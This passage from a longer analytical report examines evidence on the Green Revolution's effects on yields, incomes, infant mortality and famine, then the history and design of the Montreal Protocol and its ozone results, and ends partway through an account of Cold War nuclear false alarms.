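Gollin and colleagues rely less on simulation. For each of 16 crops, they found the year in which an international centre released the first improved variety: 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice, 1983 for sorghum and 1984 for cassava, for example. No single developing country chose these dates. They then compared each crop's yield with the yields of other crops in the same country and year, which removed the effects of droughts, new roads and anything else that affected all crops alike. Before a release, the yields followed the same trend. Ten years after it, the improved crop's yield had risen 9 per cent relative to the others, and after 40 years it had risen 75 per cent.

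They next calculated how much each of 90 countries stood to gain, based on the crops it grew in the early 1960s. The estimated gain for cereals is about 1.3 per cent a year, or 68 per cent over 40 years. If a country got 80 per cent of its crop value from improved cereals and the rest from crops without new varieties, its overall yields would therefore rise by about 55 per cent. If the share was 20 per cent, they would rise by about 14 per cent. The actual average gain by 2010 was 44 per cent.

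Comparing the incomes of more and less exposed countries, they estimate that a ten-year delay would have made people in developing countries 17 per cent poorer in 2010. The total loss by then would have been about $83 trillion, or roughly one year of world output. Without the Green Revolution, incomes would have been about half what they were, but they consider this scenario somewhat implausible because commercial or national breeders would probably have developed similar varieties later. Evidence from China supports this view. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* notes that Chinese farmers began adopting high-yielding varieties before the Green Revolution, although most of these varieties came in the 1970s and 1980s.

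The income figures deserve less confidence than the yield figures. The countries that grew most wheat and rice were largely in Asia, where several economies also took off through manufacturing for export. Gollin and colleagues check that the more exposed countries were not growing significantly faster before 1965, which helps, but it cannot rule out something else that favoured them later. The economist Jacob Moscona, using a similar design, found that the new varieties helped farming but shrank manufacturing, and he found no gain in national income. (Gollin had also served on a panel that assesses the work of CGIAR, the network that now runs the international centres, and CGIAR initiated the 2003 study.)

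Borlaug argued that higher yields would save forests, because farmers could grow the same food on less land. But farmers may also clear more land when a crop becomes more profitable. *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares* (Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues, 2013) covers the years up to 2004. It used a model of the world economy to estimate how the new varieties affected crop prices and how prices affected farmers' use of land. *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses* (Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues, 2025) used a much finer map and newer data, and estimated that about 16 million hectares had been saved by 2015, slightly more than the area of England and Wales. Cropland grew faster in many of the places that gained most from the new seed, and more slowly in places that faced cheaper competition.

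These savings are small compared with those from a naive calculation, which assumes that growing today's harvest at 1960s yields would require a continent's worth of extra farmland. Without the new varieties, food would have cost more, so people would have eaten less and farmers elsewhere would have farmed their existing land more intensively.

### Did it save a billion lives?

Borlaug probably saved fewer than the billion lives his admirers often credit him with. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1997 that Borlaug's kind of farming might have prevented a billion deaths. Even Ehrlich predicted only hundreds of millions. Spread over 1965 to 2000, a billion deaths would be about 29 million a year, when the whole world recorded roughly 50 million a year from all causes.

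The nearest thing to a test measures infant mortality. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys in which rural mothers in 37 countries reported the births and deaths of about 600,000 children. Lacking local records of who planted what, it predicts adoption from maps of where each crop grew and national figures on how quickly each crop's new varieties spread. Infant mortality fell faster than the national trend in places where predicted adoption rose faster. The paper estimates that the new varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, while the overall rate fell from 18 per cent to 8. A separate district-level study in India found an effect of similar size.

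UC San Diego's *Green revolution saved over 100 million infant lives in developing world* converts this into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted per year by 2000. Applying the percentages to all of the nearly 120 million births a year in developing countries at the time gives roughly the same result. But the percentages come from a sample of rural mothers who had never moved, and the sample excludes China, so the total could be well off in either direction. The total also leaves out older children and adults.

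Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left developing countries with 223 million more people in 2010, because poorer families would have had more children, and these extra births would have outnumbered the extra deaths. This counts against the claim that the Green Revolution saved a billion lives. Their method assumes that a world without the new seed would have behaved much like the countries that benefited least, so it may not account for a collapse in food supply. Still, no comparable study supports a billion. About a hundred million infant deaths averted is a defensible estimate, and most of those children would have died of the ordinary effects of poverty rather than in a famine.

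### Who could buy the food

The economist Amartya Sen gave a deeper reason for doubt in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even when the food supply falls only slightly. Suppose a farm labourer works five days a week and each day's wage buys 2 kilograms of rice. If a drought halves the work and the price of rice doubles, the week's wages buy 2.5 kilograms instead of 10, even if the country's harvest has fallen by only a tenth.

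The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps 3 million people, yet Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below its recent average and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. The 1974 famine in Bangladesh came after floods destroyed rural jobs, in a year when food per person was relatively plentiful. Estimates of the deaths range from the government's 27,000 to 1.5 million. Critics reply that the Bengal crop statistics were poor and that Sen underrated a fungus that had damaged the rice. The dispute affects how much of the Bengal famine can be attributed to scarcity, but it matters much less for stopping a famine, because in either case a government has to get food or money to the people who have lost their incomes.

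Under India's Famine Codes of the 1880s, officials were to watch for rising prices and migration, and to respond by offering paid work. The drought of 1966-67 left 34 million people in the state of Bihar short of food and water. The government and foreign charities brought in grain, ran public works and kitchens, and sold food cheaply. Critics called the relief late and inadequate, and people died, but nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943 happened again. Semi-dwarf wheat contributed little to the relief, because India's first really large harvest of it came in the spring of 1968. American grain was much more important during the drought, despite the conditions the United States attached to it.

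Maharashtra faced a worse crisis in the early 1970s. After several years of drought, public works there employed nearly 5 million people at the peak, and the state avoided a famine.

Some scholars go further and doubt that India faced a Malthusian famine, one in which population outgrows the food supply. The historian Nick Cullather has argued that officials in both countries exaggerated the danger, in Johnson's case partly to win support in Congress for his food policy. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone points out that Indian grain output grew about as fast before the new seed arrived as afterwards. American wheat imports relieved the shortage but were also partly a cause of it, because the cheap wheat held down the price Indian farmers could get.

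India probably could not have gone on as before, though, because about half of the earlier growth in grain output came from farming more land, and the country was running short of good land to add. Higher yields also address Sen's concern, whether people can afford food, because cheaper grain lets a wage buy more. Relief programmes need grain to distribute, and from the 1970s India could take much of it from its own reserves, without waiting for an American president to release a shipment. Plentiful grain still does not reach everyone. Von der Goltz and colleagues found that across their whole sample the new varieties clearly reduced deaths among boys, while the effect for girls was smaller and uncertain.

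The evidence suggests that relief prevented a famine in 1967 and that the new varieties made later famines less likely and hunger less severe. Nobody has shown that the varieties prevented the deaths of hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

### What the fields lost

Farmers who grow varieties that need a lot of water and fertiliser deplete groundwater, and the runoff pollutes rivers and wells. This pollution harmed some of the same infants whom the extra food was helping. The International Growth Centre's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* reports that babies were more likely to die within a month of birth if fertiliser chemicals had contaminated the water around the time of conception. Von der Goltz and colleagues' estimate should already include much of this harm, since it compares total infant deaths.

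Farmers also gave up most of their old varieties. According to *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*, the area under traditional varieties in Asia fell from 156 million hectares to 19 million. Breeders may need genes from those varieties when a new disease appears, although seed banks preserve some of them.

The usual reply is that the alternatives were worse. Mantell (2003) quotes Evenson and Gollin's view that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" could have fed so many more people with less environmental damage. This is a good answer to people who think India should have refused the seed, but it does not justify the subsidised electricity that encouraged farmers in Punjab to keep pumping groundwater, or the subsidies that made overusing nitrogen cheap, because governments could have introduced the varieties without those policies.

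Dependence on fertiliser is a risk too. The World Hunger Education Service's *India's Conquest of Famine* warns that a blockade has cut off Middle Eastern supplies on which Indian farming depends, which could hurt the harvest.

### Paying for the next varieties

Breeding the first semi-dwarf varieties was close to a single-best-effort problem, in which one successful effort is enough for everyone. Two foundations, a few governments and some good scientists could do it without a treaty to prevent free riding. Putting the varieties to use then took many separate efforts by national breeders, ministries and farmers, but each country got most of the benefit of its own work. This made collective action easier than it was for smallpox, a weakest-link problem in which one country's failure could undo the progress of the others.

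Free riding could still hold back the next round of research. Donors formed CGIAR in 1971 to share the cost, and its budget reached nearly $1 billion a year by about 2021, which is small compared with even a small fraction of the gains that Gollin and colleagues estimate. Developing countries have more than tripled their own annual spending on agricultural research since 1981, according to Baldos and colleagues, but the money has not gone evenly to the places that need it. In a statement that Medical Xpress (2020) reprinted, von der Goltz and colleagues said they were alarmed by the steady decline in funding for cereal breeding in sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the fewest modern varieties.

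Foreign funding became less secure in 2025. The United States, long one of CGIAR's largest donors, dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and ended most of the farm research USAID had funded at American universities. Britain, another major donor, decided to cut its overall aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. A new variety takes years to breed and more years to spread, so farmers may not feel the effect of these cuts until the 2030s.

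## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

No country could protect its ozone layer alone, so governments dealt with ozone loss through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has since joined. Companies had sold CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, since the 1930s, first for refrigerators and later for spray cans, foams and cleaning electronics. Customers liked them because they do not burn or poison people and react with few other substances.

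### From spray cans to the Antarctic

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the atmosphere. Since CFCs hardly react near the ground, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then break down more ozone. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, one chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

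Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but consumers began buying fewer sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because butane and similar gases worked and cost less. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years after 1974, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its forecast of the eventual ozone loss, from about 7 per cent in 1976 to over 16 per cent in 1979, and then to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

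Because the science was so unsettled, governments could agree only on a framework. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to research, monitoring and further talks, but not to any cuts. Each side had proposed the measure that would require the least change at home. The countries that wanted controls, known as the Toronto Group, had proposed banning CFCs in aerosols, which several of them had already done. The European Community had proposed a cap on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching.

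Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer of pure ozone 1 millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* reports that nobody had seen a value below 220 before 1979. The lowest reading was 194 that year and 124 in 1985. In the polar winter, normally harmless chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds and release chlorine in an active form, which destroys ozone when the sun returns. The forecasting models of the time did not include these reactions.

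The delegates agreed to leave the Antarctic ozone hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet say what caused it. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, cited by the International Science Council, recalled that aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica when governments signed the treaty. The first cuts therefore rested on forecasts of a slow, worldwide thinning of the ozone layer. The hole did frighten the public, and IISD treats it as a catalyst for the treaty. It had a clearer effect after the signing, when scientists had traced it to CFCs and governments decided that the first cuts were too small.

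Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), also helped advance the talks. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how he announced that countries would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987, met the difficult delegates in private, and then made his own proposals based on what they had told him.

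### What the treaty required

The 1987 text set modest cuts. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, reduce it by 20 per cent from 1993, and halve it from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. These cuts would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs last for 50 to 100 years or more in the air, so halving emissions would only have slowed their build-up. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated in 1988 that just stopping the build-up would take an immediate cut in emissions of about 85 per cent.

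Governments could choose which CFCs to give up first, because the limits applied to a total weighted by how much ozone a tonne of each destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, counts as 0.8. A country using 100 tonnes of each would start at 180 and have to halve that to 90. It could do so by giving up all its CFC-113 and only 10 tonnes of CFC-11, if that was cheapest.

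The treaty was also easy to tighten. Members can speed up the cuts in a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which a two-thirds vote can make binding on everyone within months. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Most of the protection came from these later decisions.

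Panels of experts told the treaty's members what was possible. The treaty requires scientific, environmental, technical and economic reviews at least every four years, and the panels present options without recommending a policy. The technical panel recruited engineers from industry because the newest methods had not yet appeared in journals. This gave companies a say, but it also meant that a firm claiming it needed CFCs had to convince engineers who might already have stopped using them.

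Developing countries that used little CFC got ten extra years to make each cut. China and India, where most households did not yet own a refrigerator, still refused to join, because the substitutes would cost more and Western companies would own the patents. In London the industrial countries created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which China did in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. The Stimson Center puts total contributions at $5 billion by late 2023.

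Exemptions cover uses that members agree have no adequate substitute. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years under this rule. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is an example of how exemptions can go wrong. American strawberry and tomato growers lobbied to keep it, and members agreed to count "significant market disruption" as a reason for an exemption. Growers kept using it for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline, then replaced it without the disruption they had predicted.

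Compliance depends mainly on annual reports from each government, which a committee of ten members reviews. The weakness of this system is that governments report on themselves. A government that expects to miss a target can say so and ask for help. After Russia did this in 1995, the committee drew up a timetable, donors paid to close the Russian plants, and production there ended in 2000. Member countries can suspend a country's trading rights, but they have mostly relied on publicity and money.

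### Five members out of ten

The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards, but found that customs officers could not identify them. Non-members that met the treaty's limits were exempt from the trade restrictions, so the penalty fell on countries that kept using the chemicals.

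Penalties of this kind can give the ten-country free-rider game a tipping point. Suppose an outsider loses 0.15 in trade for each member. Each payment still costs 1 and gives every country 0.3, so joining costs a country a net 0.7. Joining also saves it the 0.15 it would lose for each existing member, so it pays to join once at least five others are in. With four others in, a country gets 0.5 inside and 0.6 outside. With five, it gets 0.8 inside and 0.75 outside, and with all nine it gets 2 inside and 1.35 outside. If nobody has joined, though, the first country to join ends up with −0.7.

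The Protocol dealt with this risk by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In the ten-country game, a treaty that takes effect once a sixth country joins deals with the same risk.

This simplification leaves out what members lose by restricting trade. If each member loses 0.05 for every country outside, a country joining five others faces four outsiders and would get 0.6, compared with 0.75 if it stayed out. The tipping point moves up to six others. A larger loss moves it further and makes the threat to restrict trade harder to believe. For CFCs the loss was small, because members could buy refrigerators from each other. Barrett argues that the restrictions even helped members by stopping factories from moving to countries without controls.

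Barrett and Dannenberg also used a laboratory game to test the idea of linking trade to a public good. Groups attempted the link less often when it needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when any single player could impose it. But with the majority requirement, they coordinated on the good outcome more often and did better overall.

The trade restrictions and the fund may both have drew countries into the Protocol, and their effects are hard to separate. China and India stayed out despite the threat of restrictions and joined after they were offered money, so the threat alone wasn't enough for them. Taiwan offers better evidence that the threat worked. It could not join, because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, and it could not draw on the fund. It still cut its CFC use on the treaty's schedule, largely to protect its exports. Together with Wagner's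 finding that early members drew in others, this suggests that the restrictions mattered, particularly for exporters.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they harmed health. It looked for substitutes until about 1980, then largely gave up, because the candidates would cost several times as much and no government seemed likely to make customers buy them. In September 1986 the American industry's lobby group accepted limits on growth, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment.

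DuPont still did not want a phase-out. In early March 1988, six months after the treaty, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify one. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to IISD, DuPont closed its last CFC plant in 1999.

DuPont seems to have supported international limits on CFCs in 1986 because it expected further controls at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. American producers had lost their aerosol market in 1978 while European producers kept theirs, and a lawsuit by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was about to force the EPA to decide on further controls. The prospect of selling expensive patented substitutes in place of cheap CFCs probably made DuPont's decision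 easier, and CFCs were only about 2 per cent of its sales. Some people think this prospect was why DuPont backed the treaty, but a company with such a plan would hardly have argued against a phase-out three weeks before announcing one.

Accounts differ on whether the substitutes came before the treaty or because of it. In one account, companies accepted controls only after they had found replacements, while the Stimson Center says they changed strategy after seeing that controls were inevitable. The order depended on the use. Replacements for CFCs in spray cans existed in the 1970s. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, chemists knew of a suitable molecule, HFC-134a, but nobody made it commercially, and producers began joint safety testing only after governments had signed the treaty. Electronics manufacturers found solutions that almost nobody had expected. They could clean circuit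 boards with water or citrus-based solvents, or solder them so that they needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian company, reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving $4 million.

The evidence mostly supports the view that companies developed substitutes for CFCs because they expected controls. Chemists knew the molecules but had no reason to develop them, as DuPont's abandoned research shows. Companies largely discovered the low cost of replacing CFCs once they had to look for alternatives.

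### Why the Reagan administration agreed

President Ronald Reagan's administration generally opposed new regulation, but it negotiated for larger cuts than Europe or Japan wanted. This was partly because of the lawsuit, since the alternative to a treaty might have been rules for American companies alone. It was also partly because the expected benefits far exceeded the costs. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates cover many decades and put a high value on each life, but even a fiftieth of the estimated benefit from acting alone would have exceeded the cost.

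The Reagan administration was divided. In 1987 Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, resisted strict international controls, and newspapers reported that he preferred people to protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream, an idea critics ridiculed. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wanted a strong treaty, and in June Reagan sided with them. It is not known exactly why, though some writers point out that doctors had removed skin cancers from his nose. The fullest account of the negotiations is by Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation and so had reason to judge the result favourably.

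### The world without the treaty

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Large polar losses lasted all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics grew so cold that the reactions behind the Antarctic ozone hole began there too. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during the northern summer.

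Other researchers have estimated the harm that such losses would have caused. The International Science Council cites an estimate that the Protocol will prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. IISD cites a much larger projection, of 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths avoided by 2100 in the United States alone. That averages nearly 4 million cases a year in one country, so the two figures are compatible only if most of the harm would have come late in the period, after decades of growth in CFC use. In 2021, a team led by Paul Young of Lancaster University found that without the Protocol the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, partly because CFCs trap heat and partly because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

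These models are better evidence about the chemistry than about how much the treaty achieved. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies production tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and governments would not have let that continue while two-thirds of the ozone disappeared. A more realistic alternative is that countries would have adopted their own controls, later and weaker than the Protocol, and the chemicals would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades after everyone stopped producing them.

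Simulations of shorter periods are more convincing because governments would have had less time to react. In 2015 a team led by Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds estimated that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and that the cold winter of 2011 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic. Losses of that size would have harmed people in the far north and south, though far less than the disaster modelled for 2065.

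### CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 the Protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Without new emissions, the amount in the air falls by about 2 per cent a year, so scientists can estimate how much the world is still releasing by measuring the actual fall. Old refrigerators and buildings leak some CFC-11, but this should gradually decline.

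In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and that the source was in eastern Asia. Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. The following year, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

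The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal production sites and prosecuted some of the people running them. By 2019, measurements showed that global emissions and those from eastern China had returned to about their earlier levels. Because emissions fell quickly, the temporary increase should have only a small effect on the ozone layer.

The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because the illegal producers did not report to the Chinese government, which then had nothing to report to the Protocol. Scientists found it using instruments that various governments had funded for research. They could not locate the rest of the increase because much of the world has no stations close enough. That coverage is getting worse, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization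 (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

### Signs of recovery

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The size of the hole is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) put the greatest shortfall of ozone that year at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 a strong ring of polar winds kept the air cold, and the hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring.

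Even the 2026 hole showed some evidence of recovery. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The hole was also shallower than other large ones. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) gives a minimum of 105 Dobson units at the South Pole, compared with the record low there of 92 in 2006.

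A 2025 study in *Nature* gave stronger evidence that Antarctic ozone is recovering because levels of the chemicals are falling. Peidong Wang and Susan Solomon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with several colleagues, used climate models to work out how this fall should change the ozone at each altitude and in each month. Natural variation seldom produces the same pattern. They found the pattern in satellite records from 2005 onwards, with 95 per cent confidence by 2018. They did not test how much of the fall in the chemicals governments would have brought about without the treaty.

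WMO and UNEP publish the main scientific assessment of the ozone layer. The executive summary of the newest edition is on NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Besides the usual measurements, the assessment covers proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could affect ozone. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments kept their current policies.

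The ozone layer's recovery may be delayed because the treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent had escaped. By the study's estimate, these emissions could delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to 2073.

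That date is later than the 2040 projection for most of the world, probably because the two measure different things. The later date appears to be when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels. Ozone should return to its 1980 level sooner, because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

### Was it an easy problem?

A commenter on Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum post celebrating the Protocol called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", citing a concentrated industry, very few plants and simple substitutes. On this view, people who use the treaty as a model for harder problems misread it.

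Much of the objection that CFCs were an easy case is right. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers. CFCs were a small business even for the largest of them, and the United States, which accounted for about a third of world production and use, had good reason to act alone. The treaty's record also supports the objection, because the same rules and panels worked less well on harder chemicals. Methyl bromide had determined defenders, and its phase-out was slow. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil, now does more damage to the ozone layer than any other gas people emit, and the treaty's members have never brought it under the treaty's controls.

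The problem looked much harder in 1987 than it does in hindsight. CFCs had few producers, but those producers had resisted controls for over a decade, and thousands of other companies did not know how to make their products without CFCs. According to the International Science Council's summary of *Fixing the Climate*, Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that governments began with only a thin consensus about the danger and left companies and local regulators to find solutions by experiment. Regular reviews then spread what worked and let members tighten the targets. If Sabel and Victor are right, the problem was easy partly because the treaty made it easier.

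Their argument explains the substitutes better than it explains the politics. Regular reviews could lead to a cheap way to clean circuit boards, but they could not change how much CFCs mattered to DuPont or how much the United States stood to gain. Those advantages existed from the start and made a first agreement possible. The treaty's design then turned that agreement from a halving of CFC use in rich countries into a nearly complete phase-out everywhere.

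The phase-out also created a new problem, because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to phase down HFCs as well, which IISD says could avoid 0.4°C of warming by 2100. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), members are now trying to phase down HFCs while finishing the phase-out of HCFCs, an earlier generation of substitutes that still do some harm to ozone.

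## Nuclear near-misses and the safeguards that followed

Governments had years to study ozone loss and could follow a weak first treaty with a stronger one, but a nuclear war could have begun within half an hour of a false alarm. On several occasions between 1962 and 1995, officers or leaders had to judge whether an attack was coming, sometimes within minutes, and few could ask the other side. Several of these scares led the American and Soviet governments to agree on measures meant to give future decision-makers better information and more time.

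### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy set up a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion.

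On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted only the first offer. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, and the Jupiters were gone by the following April.

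Historians now accept that the exchange took place, although for years the public believed that Khrushchev had simply given way to threats. Historians disagree about how much the exchange mattered. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw when Dobrynin's report reached him, so the promise may have made it easier for him to keep to his decision without causing it.

While Robert Kennedy was negotiating, the Soviet submarine B-59 may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the US Navy used practice depth charges to signal to Soviet submarines, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused. "A guy named Arkhipov saved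 the world," a historian told reporters in 2002, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

The historian directed the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Its later account (National Security Archive, 2022) is more complicated. In that account, B-59 had surfaced at night because its batteries were exhausted, and American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on, firing cannon. Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

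Several submariners later said that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them had witnessed the exchange on the tower, and one, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov did witness it, and in a 1997 talk he did not claim to have stopped a launch. He said only that it soon "became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the submarine. He may have been protecting the navy's reputation, since he resented the story's publication and the commanders had left it out of their 1962 report. Arkhipov probably prevented a terrible mistake, but he saved the world only if the crew would have fired and Kennedy would have responded by attacking the Soviet Union.

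### Two false attacks at NORAD

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had a false alarm on 9 November 1979. Staff were testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live warning screens. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

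Harold Brown, the defence secretary, defended the system in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers noticed anomalies within a minute, because the screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles while the radars were working normally and had detected none. He wrote that the officers decided in less than six minutes that the attack was false. But according to another set of documents from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an interest in the more reassuring one.

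The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, about a call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other sensors showed nothing. But the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and Odom's notes have made historians doubt the story. Odom certainly received a night call himself, which the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) dates to 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a single missile off Oregon. Brzezinski may also have been remembering the following June, when an alarm began at 2:26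 a.m. and the faulty numbers consisted of twos and zeros, like the 2,200 in the story.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the best account of the June 1980 alarm. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, saw two missiles on its screens and then more, and ordered crews to start their engines.

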